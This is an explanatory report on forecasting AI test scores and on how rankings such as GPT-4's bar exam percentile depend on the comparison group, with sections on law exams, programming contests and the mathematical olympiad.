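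The uncertainty matters most when people need high reliability. If steps succeed or fail independently, a model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about ten with 99% reliability. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure confidently how long a task models can complete with even 95% reliability.

### How well researchers can predict scores

To forecast a test score, researchers usually fit a curve to results from smaller models and extend it. A simple power law has no bends, so it cannot describe a score that stays flat and then takes off. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), joined several power laws smoothly end to end. With one join, or break, the formula for a score *Q* at compute *C* is

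*Q* = *a* + *bC*^(−*c*₀) (1 + (*C*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*).

The curve's exponent is −*c*₀ when *C* is far below *d*, because the last bracket is then close to 1, and −(*c*₀ + *c*₁) when *C* is far above *d*. The constant *f* sets how gradually the exponent changes.

With enough breaks, such a formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past results is weak evidence that it will predict new ones. Caballero and colleagues report that it also extrapolates accurately and usually needs only a few breaks. But estimating where a break is requires results from near or beyond it. If every available model is still on the plateau, the formula can't predict when the score will rise.

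*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found a close fit between loss and performance on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

Small choices in the experiment could also change how loss appeared to relate to test scores. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. But some of the irregularity comes from limited data. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no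 questions, showed no trend in one study mainly because the models had such similar losses, and a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of losses.

Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers 20% scores a point. If it still gives the right answer 40% but gives one wrong answer 50%, it scores nothing, although its loss on the right answer is the same.

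Researchers at Apple got better forecasts by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss compounds the errors of both steps. They predicted accuracy *Q* directly, with

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ,

where *A* and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The rule produces an S-shaped curve, and it has the same form as the all-or-nothing score in the ten-step example, with compute in place of data.

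Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and evaluated them on 12 tests. They fitted the rule to the smaller training runs, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken scaling law, though each method did better on six of the tests. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. These forecasts are good, but the researchers left out the hardest case by discarding results less than five points above chance. The 6.7-fold range is also modest compared with the roughly 70-fold increase in compute from each GPT generation to the next.

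Forecasts across larger increases in compute are sometimes possible. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, although results on individual problems could get worse as models grew. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts accuracy at about 18 times the compute by replacing the general loss with task-specific measures, which change smoothly even when accuracy does not.

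Poor tuning may also make scaling look less regular than it is. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The researchers could see no scaling law for loss when they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 they could fit one accurately, even using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They still warn that small errors build up when researchers extrapolate the loss.

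The argument connecting loss to ability relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or settings. The result holds only if all the models learn from the same pretraining data. A developer who adds a new kind of text can therefore raise or lower the exam score that goes with a given loss, and has to test the new model to measure the effect.

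## What a top 1% exam result would measure

A model's rank on a test depends on the people it is compared with as well as its score, so even a perfect forecast of the score would not show whether the model ranks in the top 1%. The best-documented example is GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a score of 298 out of 400 and placed it around the top 10% of test takers. Among people who passed the exam, the same score is at about the 45th percentile.

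### The exam and GPT-4's score

The exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half the points come from multiple-choice questions in seven areas of law. The other half come from essays, in which candidates apply the law to an invented case, and from practical tasks, in which they draft something like a legal memo from a set of documents. A strong score on one part can make up for a weak score on another. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

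Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, describe the tests behind OpenAI's claim.

| Part | Content | Time | Maximum points | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Essays | 6 questions | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Practical tasks | 2 tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |
| Total | | 12 hours | 400 | 297 |

OpenAI's total is one point higher. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the average candidate. Two members of the team, a law professor and a licensed attorney, gave the written answers an average grade of 4.2 out of 6. The points for written work are proportional to this grade, so 70% of the maximum grade became 140 of the 200 points.

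GPT-4's percentile is disputed, but there is little doubt that it passed. Its score would have been 24 points above the pass mark even in Arizona, which had the highest mark at 273.

### How the rank depends on the other candidates

OpenAI cited no source for the 90th percentile figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely source in an early draft by Katz's team, where a footnote mentions a percentile chart from a recent exam. Reuters reported in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) that that exam was the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

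Most new law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many who fail try again in February. In 2025, repeat takers made up 61% of February candidates but only 19% of July candidates, according to The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026). The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2025), which writes the exam and publishes the magazine, put the July share nearer 23%, while the magazine counts anyone new to a state as a first-time taker. Repeaters do worse even on the same exam. In February 2025 they averaged 129.0 on the multiple-choice section, compared with 135.1 for first-time takers, according to Zaretsky's *February Bar Exam MBE Score Sinks To All Time Record Low Again* (2025).

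Martínez compared GPT-4 with increasingly strong groups. He started with July candidates in Illinois, then left out repeat takers, and finally left out everyone who failed, since they can't practise law.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
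| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. Its rank falls most on the written half, which Martínez considers closer to a lawyer's daily work.

A model's rank also depends on which year's candidates it is compared with. The Illinois chart for July dates from 2018, and The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* shows that the national multiple-choice average that July was 139.5, the lowest for any July from 2016 to 2025. By July 2025 it had risen to 142.4. Examiners adjust these scores for the difficulty of each year's questions, so the difference reflects the candidates. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) puts the July 2026 average at 140.7, so a model with an unchanged score would have ranked higher than in 2025.

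The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* gives more recent national average scores of 260.0 for February 2025 and 285.5 for July 2025. If scores follow a bell curve, 298 is at the 90th percentile in February and the 64th in July. OpenAI's claim of "the top 10% of test takers" is therefore accurate for the February exam, but only 27% of the year's candidates sat it. Among everyone who took the exam in 2025, 298 is at about the 71st percentile, so the claim was misleading.

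### How to calculate the percentiles

Martínez could not find a published distribution of total scores for first-time takers, so he assumed a normal distribution, or bell curve, which requires only a mean and a standard deviation. First-time takers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, according to NCBE data. Because examiners scale written scores to have about the same average and spread, he doubled that average to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

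He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate, using

σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*,

where σ is the standard deviation, *x* is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and *z* is the number of standard deviations between them. A table of the normal distribution gives *z* for any failure rate. New York's pass mark is 266, or 21.6 points below the mean. If 27% of first-time takers fail, *z* is −0.61 and σ is about 35, which is also the value that Martínez's percentiles imply.

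GPT-4's score is (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, 62% of people score below that point, which matches his figure for first-time takers.

To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone with a total score below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-time takers, 31 score below 270 and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including the 31 who failed, so it outscores 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

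The table of results in his paper correctly gives the 45th percentile for this group, but the abstract gives the 48th. The 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, which is higher than the scores of 64 in 100 first-time takers and therefore of 33 of the 69 who passed. The abstract's figure may be left over from Martínez's 2023 version of *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, where he also gave the 48th percentile but estimated the standard deviation differently. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on legal AI, cites the 45th.

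The 15th percentile for written work is less secure. To calculate it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270, even though some of them passed because of strong multiple-choice scores. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic. If the correlation between the two halves is 0.8, instead removing everyone who failed overall puts GPT-4 at about the 18th percentile, still far below its rank on the whole exam.

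### Whether the score itself was right

Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half 50 times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result, but its score depended heavily on the prompt. When he only asked it to answer each question, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. These results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164, which rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

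The written score is harder to check. Official graders train for the job, follow detailed guidelines, and start by all grading the same 30 anonymous essays so that they apply the same standard. Katz's team had no official guidelines and compared GPT-4's work with good answers by real candidates, whose grades were unpublished. The two graders knew which answers came from GPT-4. They tried to grade conservatively and showed samples to other lawyers, who gave the same or higher grades, but they acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process. The team also gave GPT-4 the essay questions one part at a time, slightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers.

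Small differences in grading can change GPT-4's rank considerably. Half a grade more on every written answer would add about 17 points, raising its total to 315 and its rank among first-time takers from the 62nd percentile to the 78th. Half a grade less would lower its rank to the 43rd.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by their 90th-percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which they thought had harmed law students' learning. The data support the second point a little. The February multiple-choice average fell from 134.0 in 2019 to 131.1 in 2023, though the July average fell only from 141.1 to 140.5. Neither point addresses the main objection, that most February candidates had already failed the exam.

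### The score needed for the 99th percentile

In a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For July 2025, the mean was 285.5 and the standard deviation 34.2, so a candidate would need

285.5 + 2.33 × 34.2 ≈ 365 points.

The next table repeats this calculation for the other groups. The calculation is different for people who passed, because their scores don't form a bell curve without the lower tail. Since 69% of first-time takers pass, the top 1% of those who pass is the top 0.69% of all first-time takers.

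| Comparison group | Mean | Standard deviation | Rank of 298 points | Score at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 260.0 | 30.2 | 90th | 330 |
| Both 2025 exams | 278.6 | 35.0 | 71st | 360 |
| July 2025 | 285.5 | 34.2 | 64th | 365 |
| First-time takers (Martínez) | 287.6 | about 35 | 62nd | 369 |
| People who passed (Martínez) | – | – | 45th | 374 |

The threshold varies by 44 points, more than one standard deviation. A model that scored 340 would be well within the top 1% of February candidates but only at the 90th percentile among people who passed.

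GPT-4 was 32 points short of the February threshold and 76 points short of the one for people who passed. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, so GPT-4's 85-point improvement was larger than either gap. That makes a rapid rise to the top 1% plausible, but the next 76 points may be harder to gain than the last 85. GPT-4 also could not have closed either gap on multiple-choice questions alone. Its 140 points for written work plus 188.7, the best multiple-choice score by any candidate in 2025, come to 329, just short of even the February threshold.

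### Why the top 1% is hard to measure

The normal distribution works well near the middle but can fail in the tail. For July 2025, it predicts that about 130 of the 34,090 candidates would score above 377, which was the highest actual score. It also puts the 99th percentile of that July's multiple-choice scores at 184, but the actual 99th percentile was about 177, and only 0.2% of candidates scored above about 180.

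If total scores bunch together at the top in the same way, the July threshold for the whole exam is about 352 rather than 365. Martínez's Illinois chart for July 2018 puts the 99th percentile even lower, at 340. For February 2025, the normal distribution and the actual scores both give a multiple-choice threshold of about 167. Correcting the July threshold therefore narrows its gap with February from 35 points to about 22, so much of the apparent difference comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

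A change in the spread of scores also matters more in the tail. The standard deviation of July multiple-choice scores rose from 16.9 in 2024 to 17.9 in 2025, according to The Bar Examiner (2025). That increase raises the calculated 99th percentile by more than two points but hardly affects the rank of a score close to the mean.

About 340 people were in the top 1% in July 2025, enough to locate the threshold fairly precisely if someone publishes the full distribution. On an exam with 1,255 candidates, the top 1% would be only about 13 people. Chance alone could easily change the number scoring above a fixed mark by three or four from one equally able group to the next, so a score at the 99th percentile one year might rank noticeably higher or lower the next.

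Every exam also includes only a small sample of the questions it could contain. If a model answers about 76% of questions correctly, the selection of 200 questions gives its score a standard error of about three percentage points. By Martínez's conversions, this is about five points on the multiple-choice scale. One standard error in either direction would move GPT-4's rank among first-time takers from the 79th percentile to the 70th or the 86th. Running the model 50 times on the same questions does not remove this uncertainty.

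Luck matters especially at a high cut-off, because many more people have a true ability just below it than above it. Suppose the random error on the whole exam has a standard deviation of 10 points, and total scores follow the normal distribution for July 2025. A candidate who scores exactly 365 would average about 358 on a repeat exam and have about a 31% chance of reaching 365 again. One result in the top 1% is therefore weak evidence that a candidate, or a model, belongs there.

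Some exams can't identify the top 1% because too many people get the highest grade. GPT-4 got 5 out of 5 on AP Biology, an exam for US high school students. Because 15% of students also got a 5, OpenAI could only place GPT-4 somewhere between the 85th and 100th percentiles. A few points can also decide whether a result reaches the top 1%, as on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. GPT-4 scored 169 out of 170, which ranked at about the 99th percentile, while a version that could not process images scored 165 and ranked at the 96th.

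The bar exam's maximum score does not yet hide differences between the best human candidates, since the top total in July 2025 was 23 points below it, but it could come to hide differences between AI models. Oranje (2023), writing in *AI and the Bar Exam* as NCBE's head of assessment, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score, because a system with access to so much legal expertise should be able to work out the answers. A model with a perfect score would outrank every candidate, but its percentile would not show how much better it was than the best of them. Two models with perfect scores would also look equally good, even if one was much more capable.

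Candidates also gain little from scoring far above the pass mark on a pass-fail exam, so many stop preparing once they expect to pass. In a talk that the New York State Bar Association reported, Martínez compared this to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile, where someone who could run faster has little reason to train for it. The top 1% on such an exam may therefore be easier to reach than on one where everyone tries to score as high as they can.

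Examiners also have little reason to publish percentiles when only passing counts. Illinois stopped releasing its charts in 2019, when it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam. This is partly why the dispute over GPT-4 relied on old data. NCBE now publishes national score distributions, but the exam is being phased out. FindLaw describes plans for a new version to replace it in ten jurisdictions in July 2026 and in many more by February 2028. By the end of 2028, there may be few new human scores on the old exam to compare with a model's.

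### The top 1% of which people

GPT-4 probably scored in the top 1% of all adults on the bar exam in 2023, since most adults have never studied law, though it may have ranked below the median of those who passed. Nobody can calculate the exact threshold for the top 1% because no representative sample of adults takes the exam.

Test takers are a much stronger group, but a mixed one. The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics* shows that 15% of candidates had graduated from law schools outside the United States, and 35% of them passed, compared with about 63% of all candidates. Repeat takers made up 31% of candidates. Someone who fails in February and tries again in July counts twice, which makes it easier for a model to rank highly. First-time candidates from a stated year are a better comparison for a forecast about test takers.

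Martínez calls the people who passed the bar exam "qualified attorneys", but he measured them on an exam they had just spent months studying for. Experienced lawyers might well score lower if they took it without studying, since they no longer need to remember every area of law. A model could therefore score in the top 1% of practising lawyers but below the top 1% of new graduates. Neither result would measure how well it does a lawyer's work.

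Comparing a model with specialists doesn't always lower its rank. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared both models with 1,255 plastic surgery residents on the residents' 2021 exam. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly and ranked at the 3rd percentile, while GPT-4 answered 78% and ranked at the 97th. If the residents' scores follow a normal distribution, these results imply a standard deviation of about seven percentage points and a 99th percentile of about 81%. GPT-4 would then have been about three percentage points short of the top 1%, much closer than it was on the bar exam. But the residents were doctors in training answering written questions, so even a score of 81% would not have placed GPT-4 in the top 1% of plastic surgeons.

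## How AI systems rank against people on exams and in contests

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150 on the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, a contest for high school students. That score put it in the top 1% of test takers. Its rating on Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, put it in the bottom 5% there. OpenAI published both results in a table with more than 30 others.

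OpenAI ran these exams under simulated exam conditions and did not train GPT-4 for any of them. If some of an exam's questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI also calculated a score without those questions and reported the lower score. Part of the list follows, with the previous model's results for comparison.

| Exam | GPT-3.5's percentile | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
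| SAT reading and writing | 87th | 93rd |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 80th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 raised AI's rank in biology from well below average to the top 1%, but not in English literature, where students write essays about poems and fiction. On the mathematics contest, it scored 30 out of 150, six points below GPT-3.5. How far its rank fell is uncertain because the organisers had not yet published percentiles and OpenAI had to extrapolate them. GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its weak results don't show what current models can do.

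### Law exams

AI reached the median on the LSAT in 2021. *From LSAT* (2021) describes a system with purpose-built reasoning modules that got 56.8% of the questions right, which converts to 151 on the exam's scale of 120 to 180. GPT-4 scored 163 two years later. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the April 2025 exam, which is newer than their training data. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with two of the three prompts Ku tried.

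Ku ran this test, not the developers, and marking multiple-choice answers takes no judgement. But unlike people sitting the exam, the models received one question at a time, even when several questions shared a reading passage.

The perfect scores also took some luck. Kimi got 97.2% of 1,037 questions from ten earlier exams right. A model with that accuracy has a chance of 0.972⁷⁷, or about 11%, of getting 77 questions in a row right. With two of the other prompts, Kimi missed one question and three questions. But a candidate can be in the top 1% without a perfect score. The five strongest models never missed more than three questions, which probably still gives a score above 174, the median for students admitted to Harvard Law School. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did far worse. With the simplest prompt, they got 53% and 56% of the questions right, about the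 same as the 2021 system.

The exam itself became easier for machines over those years. Analytical reasoning puzzles counted for a quarter of the 2021 system's score, and it got only 30.9% of them right. The 2025 exam had no such section.

Law school finals are a harder test because students write long answers that a professor has to judge. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland have given their own final exams to successive OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. They report in TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* that GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades between B+ and D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B.

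The professors could explain o3's two lowest grades. It got a B in Administrative Law because its training data did not include *Loper Bright*, the case in which the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent for the course. In Secured Transactions, the professors had forgotten to give it an important part of the instructions. For another exam, they gave o3 a professor's full class notes, about 70,000 words, and it did slightly worse.

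The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. It got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* They call this good but "far short of superhuman", and say that by some measures GPT-5.5 did worse than o3. A rough calculation that counts an A+ as 4.33 points and subtracts a third of a point for each step down gives an average of about 3.8 for o3's eight grades and about 3.9 for GPT-5.5's. Without o3's two explained grades, its average is 4.0.

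The professors suggest that the results may be part of a general plateau on legal tests, but they warn that the difference could be noise in a small sample. The warning deserves more weight, because each model wrote one answer to each of about eight exams, and changing a single grade would move its average by several hundredths of a point. Also, o3's three best results were already A+, the highest grade, so a better model could have improved only on the other five.

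Three A+s do not put o3 in the top 1% of law students either, because a single student in a class of 60 is 1.7% of the class. The 2025 grading was not fully blind. The professors planned to have the registrar pass a model's answers through the normal exam software so that they could not tell those answers from students' work.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's models went from the 11th percentile on the programming contest website Codeforces to the 99.8th in 2024. OpenAI estimated their ratings by simulating contests from the website's top division, according to its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The simulations used problems newer than the models' training data, the full set of tests for each problem, and limits on each program's running time and memory.

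| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training and a selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings. A competitor whose rating is *d* points above a rival's should finish ahead with probability

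1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

*o3 oh my*, by thezvi, quotes a post that gives 2469 as the rating of the median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. o3 is rated 255 points higher, so it should beat such a student about 81% of the time.

In a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI's first reasoning model was about the millionth-best competitive programmer in the world, a later one was in the top 10,000, o3 was 175th, and an unreleased model was around 50th. He thought a model might be first by the end of the year. The rank for o3 comes from comparing its simulated rating with human ratings, and none of the ranks were won in contests.

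Altman's middle two ranks fit the published percentiles. If 175th place is the 99.8th percentile, the list has roughly 90,000 competitors, and o1's 89th percentile is around 10,000th place. His starting point of millionth place was probably a loose estimate, since the list is much shorter than that.

Google has since claimed a higher rating, 3455, for Gemini 3 Deep Think, and said the model achieved it without running any code. dhuamanilu (2026), a Codeforces user, relayed the figure in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) omits GPT-5.2 from its comparison because of technical problems with OpenAI's service. Like OpenAI's ratings, Google's figure is the company's own measurement.

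Live contests provide stronger evidence, but the number of attempts can matter as much as the model. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under the same rules as the students, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit using a procedure designed by OpenAI's researchers. It scored 213 out of 600, at the 49th percentile, a rank that reflects the selection procedure and the contest rules as well as the model. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem, the same system scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold.

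In 2025, OpenAI entered general-purpose models in the IOI's online track, again under the students' time and submission limits. Five of the 330 human contestants beat them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). That put the models at around the 98th percentile, just outside the top 1%, which would have required a top-three finish.

Vals AI, an outside evaluator, keeps a leaderboard for problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its *IOI* (2026) gave both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 100% on 29 October 2026, though no students competed under the same conditions. Each test took about half an hour or less and cost between $5 and $7, which is much cheaper than any result from 2024.

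Teams of students from nearly 3,000 universities enter the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) each year, and 139 teams reached the world finals in Baku in September 2025. They had five hours to solve 12 problems, and only complete solutions counted. OpenAI's system solved all 12 and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, whom Willison (2025) quoted, said that it solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest one on the ninth.

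A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no team solved. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say it would have come second. The top 1% of 139 teams is one team, so OpenAI's system reached the top 1% of finalists and Google's narrowly missed it. Both would be far inside the top 1% of all the teams that entered the earlier rounds. The organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not check its system or how it produced them, so there is no independent record of how much computing the result took.

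AI systems have now beaten a small group of the world's best programmers. The AtCoder World Tour Finals has a heuristic division, where contestants find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem, and an algorithmic division, where they need exact solutions. In 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division, but the company's models were not good enough to enter the algorithmic one, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions against 12 human finalists, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour people.

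The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the contest's algorithmic division in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system had no internet access, but it could use a great deal of computing power while it worked, and it needed about three hours to solve one of the two hardest problems. OpenAI sponsored the event. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's system from six months earlier could not have solved most of the problems.

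### The International Mathematical Olympiad

A gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is not necessarily in the top 1% of contestants. The contest is for people under 20, and each country sends a small team of its best. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours.

Willison notes that systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42. According to VnExpress' *Chinese teen with cerebral palsy stuns world with back-to-back Math Olympiad golds*, that was the minimum for a gold medal, and 67 students reached it. A score of 35 therefore beat about 89% of the 630 contestants. Five students had full marks.

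The two companies' scores do not have the same standing. In a statement that Google released and Dawn (2025) reported, the IMO's president confirmed Google's 35 points and praised the clarity of its solutions. OpenAI instead had three former medallists grade its solutions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*.

Even when the IMO's own coordinators grade AI solutions, they may not follow the process they use for students. One coordinator wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. For students, coordinators agree marks by consulting confidential marking schemes, team leaders and one another. The coordinator also complained that no formal rules governed AI participation. This is a good reason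 to doubt small differences in marks, but a weaker reason to doubt that the systems solved five problems, since mathematicians can check a published proof at any time.

The 2026 IMO in Shanghai had 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants got the full 42 points, which beat 98.9% of this already selected group. The cutoff for its top 1% was therefore almost exactly a perfect score.

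Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, say that their models scored 42. According to Xiaohongshu's account in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished, and had to solve them without human help and submit their solutions within a time limit for the organisers to grade. But the companies announced the scores themselves, and the organisers do not appear to have confirmed them publicly, although they did confirm Google's a year earlier.

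The investor Deedy Das also gave the 2026 problems to four other AI models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four got full marks. His test was informal, so it is weak evidence about any one model. But perfect scores have now been claimed for six systems, so at least some AI systems can probably match the best few contestants. In 2024, Google's system solved four of the six problems and took two to three days.

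### How long the climb took

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, has estimated how long AI took in several fields to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. The table adds three recent cases, which start near the median rather than at beginner level.

| Field | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Higher rating than any human, 2006 | about 49 years |
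| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Best in the world, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional level | about 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| LSAT | About the median, 2021 | Perfect score, by models from 2025 | about 4 years |
| IOI | 49th percentile, 2024 | 98th percentile, 2025 | 1 year |
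| Codeforces | 62nd percentile, September 2024 | 99.8th percentile, December 2024 | about 3 months |

The Codeforces dates are when OpenAI announced the models, so the gap between them may differ from the time the research took. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview and the stronger o1 in September 2024, and the company announced o3's result that December. That was 21 months after GPT-4, which ranked below the 5th percentile in March 2023.

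The board games look slower partly because they cover a wider range of ability. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program rated about 800, a beginner's level, and ends 49 years later with one rated 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. That is a rise of about 43 points a year. At a steady pace, going from an average player's 1500 to a professional's 2200 would have taken about 16 years, a third of the full period but still much longer than any of the recent climbs. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The end date depends on the standard used, since the computer Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997.

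*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has only informed guesses about early programs, which did not play in human tournaments. The end of the crossing is clearer, since AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version could beat that AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. AI Impacts also has an estimate for StarCraft, which ends at a high professional level rather than above every human player.

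Image recognition was the fastest of the older cases, but its human benchmarks are weak. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained group was five people, who were right between 74% and 89% of the time, with a median of 81%. A program counted as correct if any of its five guesses matched the picture. AlexNet reached 84.7% in 2012, which was better than the median person but worse than the best of the five. The trained standard was one person who had practised the categories and got 5.1% of images wrong. Nobody knows how well the top 1% of people would do after serious practice, so the three years programs took to get from the untrained standard to the trained one may not measure a climb to the top 1%.

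Looking only at fields where AI has already gone from average to top level also makes its progress seem faster than it is. Suppose this takes one year in half of all fields and 20 years in the other half. After three years, AI will have reached the top level only in the one-year fields, although the average for all fields is more than ten years. Contests also attract companies that want to demonstrate a success, and companies have little reason to announce that they ranked in the middle. The Maryland law exams are useful partly because the professors published the 2026 results even though they showed no clear improvement.

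The recent cases show that a climb from average to the top 1% within two years is possible. It has happened on Codeforces, at least by OpenAI's own measurements, and the IOI entry came close in one year. Better methods, rather than more training text, seem to have driven both. OpenAI attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and more computing power when the model is used. Altman said in Tokyo that reinforcement learning had let much smaller models reach scores on many tests that he would otherwise have expected only from GPT-6. He added that a model trained this way "doesn't get better at everything", which makes a rapid climb in programming a poor basis for predicting one in law.

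## Whether a top exam result means top performance at work

A model that scores in the top 1% on a written exam could still be a mediocre lawyer or programmer, because an exam tests a few skills for a few hours. Employers and licensing bodies use the result to judge the skills it didn't test. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality examiners want to measure, such as competence in law. It has predictive validity if people with higher scores later do better at the job.

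Narrow exams can indicate how well people will do a job because human skills tend to go together. Someone who can analyse an invented contract dispute under time pressure has usually spent three years at law school, and can also read a client's email, notice that a date is missing and ask about it. The exam doesn't test those other skills, and usually doesn't need to. But training a language model on practice problems may raise its exam score without improving them, so a model could have a top lawyer's score and lack abilities that almost every lawyer has.

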